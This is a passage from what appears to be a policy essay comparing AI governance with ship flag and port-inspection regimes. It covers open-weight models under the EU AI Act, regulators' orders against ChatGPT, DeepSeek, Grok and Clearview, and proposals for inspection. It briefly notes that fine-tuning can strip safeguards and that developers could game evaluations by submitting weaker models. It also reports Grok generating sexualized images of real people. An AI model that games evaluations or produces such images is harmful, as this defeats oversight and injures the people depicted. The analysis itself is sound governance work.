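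A data center on a ship on the high seas, however, could fly a real flag of convenience. It would have to generate its own power and send its results by satellite. Panthalassa, an American company, is developing wave-powered platforms to run AI chips in this way. The platforms would be far from land because of the waves there, and nothing suggests that the company is trying to avoid AI rules.

Orbital data centers are at an early stage. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Colossus 2, a data center on the ground, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Chinese organizations launched the first 12 satellites of a computing network in May 2025. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to put up to a million satellites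 into orbit as data centers.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it, much as a ship is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, but only a "launching state" can register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or site. A state must also authorize and supervise what its companies do in space, and launching states are liable for physical damage that a satellite causes on the ground.

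These rules make an open registry for satellites less attractive than one for ships. Liberia did not have to pay for the oil on French beaches, whereas a small country that registered satellites for a fee could face a large bill if one of them crashed into a city. But the liability does not cover what an AI model on board does. If a chatbot in orbit helped someone commit fraud in Spain, Spain would have no claim under the treaty.

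Satellites also need radio links. A country can refuse to license a ground station on its territory or the frequencies a satellite uses to reach its residents. But the operator could get around a refusal by sending data down to a ground station in another country and passing it on through ordinary cables.

### Does distance free the user?

Market-based rules apply to a chatbot sold in France even if its chips are in Johor or in orbit.

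A government can enforce such rules without touching the servers, as the United States did with online gambling. In 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets, and regulators then required banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking those payments. Keeping its servers on Sealand did not protect a casino from this, because its American customers still had to pay it.

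Like copyright law on training, air pollution rules and limits on construction do stay behind when the computers move.

Distance also makes enforcement harder, because a French official has no power to switch off a data center in Malaysia. The official can still fine the developer, order it to stop selling in France, or pressure the companies that handle its payments.

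## Open-weight models and borders

Fines and blocked payments are effective against a developer that is selling something. But a hospital in Lyon can download an open-weight model for free, run it on its own computers and never deal with the developer again. The developer may not know the hospital is using it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company cannot see what people type into downloaded copies of its Llama models or what the models produce.

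Published weights resemble a ship less than anything else in AI that can cross a border. Detaining a ship stops it because it is a single object, but copies of a weights file can be in ten thousand places at once. Each copy costs almost nothing to make, and the developer needs no staff or computers in the countries where people run the model.

Ships also return to port, so an inspector in Rotterdam who misses a cracked hull may find it next year. If researchers discover a dangerous ability in an open model six months after its release, the developer can take down the download page but cannot retrieve the copies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand corrective measures from model developers and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission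 can also recall a model from the market, but recalling an open model would end the official downloads without stopping anyone from running existing copies.

### What the AI Act asks of open models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads a model to a public download site has put it on the EU market, even if the download is free. The developer, not the site, then has the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

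Open models get some relief from the Act's requirements, as the table shows. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the danger posed by the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
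| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The Act grants this relief because open models help research and growth, and because publishing the weights already makes a model fairly transparent. The weights do not reveal the training data, so the copyright and summary duties still apply. Models with systemic risk lose the exemptions because transparency does not make a very capable model less dangerous. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change these rules.

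Some of the systemic-risk duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. A developer must protect the model against theft, which matters little once anyone can download it. The developer must also keep track of serious incidents, but it cannot monitor what happens on other people's computers.

To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. The European Commission rules out licenses that forbid commercial use or require a separate license above a certain number of users. Llama's license sets such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so Llama would not count as open source under the Act.

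Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. That deadline may also apply to newer releases, because the Commission treats all versions a developer derives from one large training run as the same model.

The lack of a required EU representative matters most for enforcement. If a developer in Hangzhou publishes a model below the systemic-risk threshold, it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it does not have to appoint anyone in the EU whom the Commission could hold to those obligations.

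### When a modified model gets a new provider

People often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it a little more on their own data. The Commission treats someone who does this as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

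For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is therefore 2 × 10²⁴. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of 10²⁵ if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. A modifier who exceeds the threshold must document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

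Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's computing. The threshold therefore spares a small company that adapts a model to Portuguese tax law, but also someone who removes a model's safeguards, which can take a tiny fraction of the original computing. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes the systemic risk significantly. It has not said that it would, and it promises developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers. The guidelines justify the threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot foresee the risks of larger modifications, which seems to imply that it should plan for smaller ones.

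### Licenses that leave Europe out

A developer can also try to avoid a country's rules by excluding the country from its license. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming image-and-text Llama model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" (RightsTech, *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU*, 2024). Meta's main worry seems to have been privacy law. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* links the decision to warnings from EU data regulators about training on Facebook users' data.

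Meta's April 2025 license for Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models from people domiciled in the EU and companies with "a principal place of business" there. The license for Hunyuan Image 3.0, a model the Chinese internet company Tencent released that September, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" (Tencent, 2025).

AI law can hardly be Tencent's only reason, because Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Tencent was already using the clause by 3 December 2024, a few weeks before South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act, although the company may have expected that law.

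These exclusions do little to keep the models out of the EU. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that when Meta released Llama 3.2, it had Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, block EU downloads of the multimodal versions. But Meta lets a Texas company build a product on these models and sell it in Germany, even if the company's Berlin office works on it, while a German start-up is not allowed to do the same. The clause therefore puts European developers at a disadvantage and leaves European users exposed to the model much as they would be without it.

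Llama 4 quickly became available through other routes, and was already running on several commercial hosting services when Durner wrote about its launch in *Llama 4 released*. Tencent's Hunyuan 3D 2.0, whose license has the same exclusion, was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, and another account's repository also contains Tencent's legal notice for it.

The clauses probably deter cautious people. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for AI artists, Arunderan says they live in the EU and are unsure whether they may publish a video made with Tencent's model. Someone planning to commit fraud would presumably worry less about the license. Hugging Face could measure the effect by comparing European downloads of models that have these clauses with those of similar models that anyone may use.

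An exclusion can also move the legal duties to someone else. Suppose a developer supplies a model only outside the EU, and another company builds it into a product for sale in France. The developer is normally still the model's provider. But if it has clearly ruled out use in the EU, including inside other companies' products, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

Tencent's wording looks clear enough, but Tencent weakens its claim by offering the file on a site that Europeans can open. Meta's wording probably fails the test because Meta expressly allows foreign companies to sell Llama products in Europe. Where the duties shift, the Commission can deal with a provider that has sales to lose, but that provider may struggle to comply because it did not train the model and may know little about the training data.

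### Why so many of the models are Chinese

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) studied about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in summer 2025, then widened their lead. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) puts the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads at 41 percent.

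| Measure, 2026 | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in six months | Qwen: over 3 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million |
| Models on Hugging Face derived from them | Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506; Llama: about 32,000 |
| Share of new South Korean models built on them | 49.3% | 35.9% |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The download figures come from Hugging Face, as reported in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's counts of derived models.

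Downloads are a poor guide to the use of the most powerful models. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) account for 83 percent of downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for only 1 percent, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. One company's automated systems can also inflate the count by downloading the same file many times.

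The South Korean figure is more useful, because it shows what developers chose to build on in a country with its own AI law. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports on a think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August. The Chinese share had been 22 percent in 2025. It more than doubled in the year the AI Basic Act took effect, so the law evidently did not keep Chinese models out. (Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, but the study is South Korean.)

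Lighter regulation is a weak explanation for China's lead. No American federal law stops OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing the weights of their best models. They keep them closed because they sell access. Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish theirs. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes open release as Alibaba's strategy for making Qwen a foundation that others build on. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, 2026) gives cost and control as the main attractions for customers. Anthropic's models cost between $5 and $50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, and some companies now send only their hardest tasks to expensive models.

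Chinese developers are also regulated at home when they serve the Chinese public. Alibaba's models are foreign goods, like a ship that a Chinese owner registers in China, because Alibaba did not move to China to escape another country's law.

An open model can undergo something closer to a change of flag after release, when an organization in another country adapts and republishes it. In the first seven months of 2026, most open models above 100 billion parameters published by American organizations were adapted from Chinese ones. Many adaptations only compressed the model or prepared it for particular chips, which takes far too little computing to make the American organization a provider under the EU's test. A government that wanted to restrict Chinese models would have to trace where the weights came from, since the name on the download page could be American.

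### Who is still within reach

If the developer is out of reach, a government can turn to the companies that help people find and run the model.

Hugging Face is the obvious place for a regulator to start restricting access to open-weight models. It had 2.96 million public models at the end of July 2026, but 1.5 percent of them, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. The site has shown that it can block a model by country. As a host it has no duties under the AI Act's model rules, so a European regulator would need another law, perhaps the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting companies to act on notices of illegal content. If Hugging Face blocked a model, users could turn to Alibaba's own site, ModelScope, or get the file from someone who already has it.

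Cloud providers matter most for the largest models. The biggest Chinese open model released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or 18 H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it from companies that a government can regulate. A model with a billion parameters fits on a phone. Regulating cloud providers therefore gives a government the most control over the models that are likely to be most capable, although better compression is steadily reducing the hardware needed. A user can also rent chips in a country that does not check.

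App stores can remove an app, but they cannot remove the model weights behind it. Several governments issued orders against DeepSeek's app, but these did not stop companies from running DeepSeek's models on their own servers.

That leaves the businesses that use the model, which are the easiest for regulators to reach. A bank that screens job applicants with Qwen has staff, assets and a license to lose, and the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to its hiring system whichever model it uses. But an employer that only gives its staff access to a model already on the EU market does not have to check whether the model complies, according to a European Commission FAQ. The Act also exempts developers of open models from supplying documentation to companies that build products on them, which makes those companies' work harder.

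Controlling these intermediaries may be enough for ordinary commerce. Most companies want technical support, insurance and no trouble with regulators, so they will avoid a model that their cloud provider has dropped. Such control is much less effective against a criminal group with its own chips. ClothOff stayed online after losing access to the app stores and most social media platforms, and a private copy of a model can run without either.

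The same lack of control is partly an argument for open release. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, European customers could only wait. Nobody can switch off a model that is already on a company's own servers. The investor Xiaoyin Qu, quoted by The Decoder, argues that European companies could run Chinese models on their own chips, train them further on their own data and keep control of both. The Decoder responds that this would replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, because Chinese developers could change their licenses or withhold their best models. Such changes are a real risk for access to future versions, but a much smaller one for copies that companies already have.

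Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and they help defenders as well as attackers. Stan reports that after American models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company's investigators used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

Whether these benefits outweigh the danger depends on what the model can do, and a government needs to find that out before the weights are public. The AI Act gives the Commission some opportunity to do this, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can happen before training finishes. But CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use its formal powers only if those fail. The Office can still order changes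 to a closed model after a slow start, but the developer of an open one may publish the weights during the discussions.

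## What happened when governments made market access conditional

A port inspector can hold a ship until its owner repairs it. The closest equivalent in AI is an order that bars a foreign provider from serving a country's users until it changes its product. Nobody keeps a database of these orders like the Paris MoU's database of ship detentions, and the few well-documented cases nearly all concern privacy or sexual images. But the providers responded very differently, and the differences show when this kind of pressure works.

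### ChatGPT's four weeks out of Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used its urgent powers under the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data. The Garante (2024) also objected that ChatGPT got facts about people wrong and did not check users' ages, although it was meant for those over 13.

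OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023). Its managers met the regulator by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine demands. Seven were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object, and let them have false information about themselves corrected or deleted. It also had to ask users their age, though it could take their word for it.

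ChatGPT came back to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The order required tools only for people connecting from Italy, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) adds that some of the new information also reached users outside Europe. This is a small Brussels effect, and extending a web form from one country to a continent costs little.

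The attempt to punish OpenAI was much less successful. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, partly because it had never run the media campaign required by one of the nine demands. The regulator also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet about ChatGPT's use of data, and announced the decision that December (Garante, 2024).

The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Ireland became OpenAI's main privacy regulator in February 2024, nine months before the fine, when it recognized the company's Dublin subsidiary. The court held that the unfinished case should have moved to Ireland then.

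OpenAI had incorporated the subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach and six days before the Italian order. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) highlights these dates but notes that the court made no finding on intent. Four days is a short time to plan and register a foreign company, so OpenAI was probably already preparing the move. Whatever the motive, OpenAI got a different regulator without giving up its Italian customers, which is closer to changing a ship's flag than most publicized corporate relocations are.

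The Irish authority can still pursue the allegations, but its record on collecting fines is poor. Major companies had paid only 0.6 percent of the fines Ireland had imposed on them, according to a 2025 calculation by the privacy group noyb, quoted by PPC Land. Many of the rest were under appeal.

The ruling did less damage to the power that had worked. EU law still lets a national regulator take urgent, temporary measures against a company that another country supervises. Italy can also still fine AI companies that have no European establishment. In July 2026 it fined the American chatbot company Character Technologies €158,000, partly because the company was late to name an EU representative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

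### DeepSeek's two answers

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its chatbot reached the top of the American app charts. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked it what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. It also removed its app from the Italian app stores.

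The Garante called DeepSeek's reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data (*Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). But people in Italy could still use the website, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later.

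In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had not considered Korean privacy law when it launched. The Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that the company suspend the app while fixing the problems, and Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025) reports that DeepSeek did so on 15 February. Existing users kept their access.

The Korean investigators found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company, without users' consent. DeepSeek blocked new transfers on 10 April. It also added an age check, a privacy policy in Korean and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days.

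DeepSeek had "at least partially" adopted the regulator's recommendations, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025), so it may not have done everything the regulator wanted. But Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that recommendations a company accepts within ten days count as an official order, and the company has to report on how it carries them out.

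Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The Korean regulator had a reputation for severity because it had ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay. South Korea also had stricter rules on local representatives. Finally, DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They add that dealing with a dozen regulators at once may have overwhelmed DeepSeek, which had fewer than 200 employees.

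A second Italian case suggests another reason. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can produce false information. This time DeepSeek hired lawyers, submitted proposals three times that autumn, and offered to hold staff workshops on Italian consumer law. The authority closed the case in December without finding an infringement. According to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), DeepSeek agreed to show its warnings in Italian and report back within 120 days, or face a reopened case and a fine of up to €10 million.

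The Italian market was the same size in both cases, and DeepSeek had no more assets there in December than in January. It might have learned from its first experience, or found the AGCM more approachable. But the AGCM's demands were also easier to meet. It wanted a few sentences of Italian under the chat window, and although DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing errors, it did not have to reduce them to any particular level. (The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral settled a similar case.) The Garante objected to how DeepSeek collected and stored data, which is much harder to change.

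Other European regulators had mixed results. On 21 May 2025 the Greek regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, and DeepSeek did so within a week. The Berlin regulator asked DeepSeek to stop sending data to China or withdraw its apps, but DeepSeek did not comply. In June the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, using a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their German stores.

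Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation has helped keep DeepSeek's share of Western markets low but failed to slow it worldwide. Both claims are uncertain. Western users had plenty of other chatbots and might have ignored DeepSeek even without regulation. Its estimated share was highest in China, at 89 percent, followed by countries such as Belarus and Cuba, where American services are restricted. The claim about worldwide growth is based partly on a 960 percent rise over nine months in downloads of DeepSeek's model weights from Hugging Face, which the orders against the chatbot did not cover.

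### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Police upload a picture of a suspect, and the company's software searches the photographs for matches. Many of them show Europeans, and several regulators decided that collecting them broke privacy law.

| Authority | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
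| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting their residents' data or to delete it. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. There is no public sign that it has paid any of the fines. Noyb says EU regulators have found no way to enforce their decisions. In October 2025, it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

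Clearview did contest the British fine. A tribunal overturned it in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work it considered beyond the British regulator's reach. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed, holding that the law can apply to Clearview even though its customers are abroad, because it is a private company whose processing relates to monitoring people's behavior in Britain. The case went back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections to the fine.

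The ruling resolved an important question about the reach of British law, but it gave the regulator nothing to seize. Clearview faced more serious consequences in the United States. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide, and in 2025 a court approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23 percent stake in the company.

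European authorities could also act against Clearview's customers. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 for using the software. Such fines can keep European police from using Clearview, but they do not remove anyone's facial data from its database.

### The blocks on Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

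Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 under its rules on prohibited online content. Malaysia blocked it the next day, after deciding that X's replies to its warnings relied too much on users reporting images. The Philippines followed later that week. All three countries lifted their blocks after X promised or introduced new safeguards, Malaysia and the Philippines within two weeks and Indonesia after 22 days. Indonesia restored access on the condition that X continued to comply.

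People could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, or by using Grok inside X, which the governments had not blocked. Yet on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would stop users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

The Asian governments were only partly responsible for the change. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had already opened an investigation, and California's attorney general opened another on the same day as X's announcement. Advertisers and app stores were also watching. The new limits did not fully work. Journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks still got sexualized images of people who they said had not consented.

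Ofcom's investigation, which began on 12 January, concerned X's duties under the Online Safety Act. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut a service off. But the Act did not cover every chatbot, which Ofcom said limited what it could do about Grok's separate app and website.

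On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act to determine whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. The act allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. This inquiry is closer to a safety inspection than the privacy cases were, because it concerns what a company checked before release. A week later, French police searched X's Paris office in a criminal investigation that had grown to include the images. They could not have searched Clearview in this way because it has no office there.

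The British and EU proceedings had barely begun when Indonesia restored access. A government needs much less evidence to block a service temporarily than to defend a fine of several percent of turnover on appeal. Blocking is therefore faster, but it is also more dangerous, because a government can just as easily block a chatbot that criticizes its ministers.

### Products that stayed out of Europe

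A company can also respond to a market's rules by delaying a product's release there until it is ready to comply. Europe has had many such delays.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Rule blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
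| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months | None named |
| Apple's live translation on AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

None of these companies mainly blamed the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with theirs. Apple argued that this could compromise users' privacy and security. It also withheld a feature that lets people control an iPhone from a Mac. The feature was released in America in September 2024, and Europeans still did not have it a year later.

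The dates overstate how much European users lost because of the laws. Apple Intelligence did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish anywhere until the update that brought it to European iPhones, so most Europeans would have had to use it in English before then. Companies also often start with their home market even when no rule prevents a wider release. Google first released Bard only in the United States and Britain, and did not open it to most of the world until May 2023.

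Meta's delay was longer and had a clearer cause. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta paused the European launch of its assistant. The version that arrived nine months later had changed somewhat to suit European law. It could only chat in text, and Meta said it had not used EU users' data to train it. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after giving people a way to object.

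Companies can also use delays in lobbying. In September 2025 Apple called on the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act and cited the missing features as evidence of harm. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a delay was due to legal work and how much was meant to put pressure on the regulator. But all five products in the table did reach Europe, which suggests that their makers were unwilling to give up the European market.

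### Why some providers gave way

In the main cases the governments had few or no assets of the provider's to seize, so assets cannot explain who complied.

| Case | People in the market | How access stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 59 million | OpenAI blocked Italian users | Back in 29 days, with changes |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 59 million | DeepSeek removed its app, but the website still worked | Still banned after a year |
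| DeepSeek, South Korea | 52 million | DeepSeek suspended downloads | Back in 72 days, with changes |
| Grok, Indonesia | 285 million | The government blocked it | Back in 22 days, with promises |
| Clearview, EU and UK | about 520 million | It had no European sales to stop | No known payment |

Population does not explain much either. The largest market got nothing from Clearview, and the smallest got a long list of changes from DeepSeek. Potential revenue matters more, and Clearview had none to lose in Europe. Its search service also depends on the photographs regulators wanted it to delete, so compliance would have damaged its business everywhere.

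How easily a government can block a service seems to matter less than one might expect. DeepSeek's Korean app and ChatGPT went offline because their owners cooperated. Indonesia's block was easy to evade, but most people do not bother to evade a block, and a company that wants corporate customers or a place in the app stores has reason to avoid a ban. Where the provider did not much care, as with DeepSeek's website in Italy, the order had little effect.

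With so few cases, and with quiet agreements seldom reported, this is a plausible reading and not a measured effect.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok mostly concerned things a regulator could check remotely, such as whether an opt-out form existed or whether the chatbot would still undress people in images. No regulator asked whether the underlying model could help build a weapon, or made a foreign developer change how it trained a frontier model. A company's willingness to add an age gate in four weeks is weak evidence that it would spend months retraining its best model.

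The powers the European Commission gained in August 2026 could test this. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model offered in the EU. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code.

The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the AI Act or, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in early talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Italy's competition authority closed its case against DeepSeek in much the same way.

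No order to restrict or withdraw a model appears to have become public in the first four months. That is too short to judge the powers, because the Italian case against OpenAI took three years and ended in an annulment. The Commission will at least avoid the problem that led to the annulment, since a developer cannot move its case to the regulator in Dublin.

If a developer with no money in Europe ignored an order, the Commission would still struggle to collect a fine, as regulators did with Clearview. The large American developers have European offices and many paying customers, so they would probably comply or negotiate.

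Withdrawal also protects people less when the danger is physical or criminal. When Meta kept its assistant out of Europe, it also kept Europeans' conversations out of the assistant. But criminals abroad could still use a model withdrawn from Europe to attack European hospitals. To prevent such attacks, the Commission would need the developer to fix the model for everyone, and would have to make access to the European market worth more to the developer than the fix would cost.

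The closest precedent for that kind of repair is the new filter Anthropic added under Washington's June 2026 order. But that order was like a flag state detaining its own ship, because it came from Anthropic's home government, which had far more power over the company than Italy ever had over DeepSeek.

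## Proposals for port-style inspection of AI

The European Commission can act against a dangerous model only in the EU market, and mostly after the developer has started selling it. Several proposals would add checks on countries, data centers or chips, which would leave a developer fewer ways to avoid inspection. Governments have tried only parts of these proposals.

| Design | Who inspects | What they check | What they refuse | Who could stay outside |
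|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | An international body | A country's AI rules and how it enforces them | Imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries | Military projects, and countries that can do without the members' markets |
| Cloud gatekeeping | Companies that rent out computing | Customers' identities and how much computing they use | Computing capacity | Developers with their own data centers |
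| Conditional chip exports | The exporting government | Buyers, their owners and their customers | Advanced chips | Anyone with enough chips already, or with another supplier |
| Mutual recognition | An evaluator in the developer's country | Safety tests of the model | Models without accepted tests | Developers that do not sell their models |
| Agreed capability limits | Nobody named yet | How capable the model is | Going past a limit without safeguards | Labs that do not sign |

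### The rule that tanker owners obeyed

Inspectors can only enforce a rule if they can see whether it is being followed. Shipping provides good evidence of this because one treaty applied two kinds of rule to the same tankers.

After delivering its oil, a tanker used to wash out some of its tanks, fill others with seawater as ballast, and later pump the oily mixture into the sea. An average tanker could lose 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995). The MARPOL treaty limits these discharges to 60 liters per mile outside coastal zones, and to one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity per voyage. About 0.4 percent of the cargo clings to the tanks, so the per-voyage limit allows a ship to discharge only a sixtieth of that oil.

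MARPOL also requires large tankers, depending on their age, to have separate tanks for ballast water, a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, or both. The separate tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful handling of the waste oil could save $17,000 per voyage. From these figures, one would expect owners to obey the discharge limits and resist the equipment rule.

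Captains widely broke the discharge limits, but owners almost always fitted the required equipment. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) describes compliance with the equipment rule as "dramatically higher" and attributes the difference to the design of the rules, since both rules applied to the same countries over the same period.

A captain can discharge oil far from any witness, and only the flag state's courts could prosecute a breach of the 60-liter limit. Inspectors can see a missing ballast tank in any port, or before the ship leaves the yard, and can detain the ship for it. The $17,000 saving may also have been a weak incentive, because the oil often didn't belong to the shipowner.

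AI has several candidates for the role of the ballast tank.

| Candidate | What an inspector could see | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Whether they exist and are complete | Write them and ignore them |
| Evaluations | How the model performs in the test | Submit a weaker version, or train the model for the test |
| Security measures | Access controls, logs and network connections | Relax them after the visit |
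| Records of compute | Chips, hours and electricity used | Split the work among several providers |

Documents are the easiest to check and probably the least useful. Some security measures are more like a ship's ballast tank, because they work whatever the staff do. For example, a data center's outgoing connection could be too slow for a thief to copy the model weights quickly. Records of compute are also fairly hard to fake, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

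But a separate ballast tank removes the cause of the pollution, and no known device does the same for a dangerous AI model. Good security makes a model harder to steal without making it safer to use. Inspectors would therefore still need evaluations, whose results depend on how thorough the tester is and on whether the developer submits the version it actually uses.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work in four steps:

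1. The organization sets minimum standards. A country might have to license frontier models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
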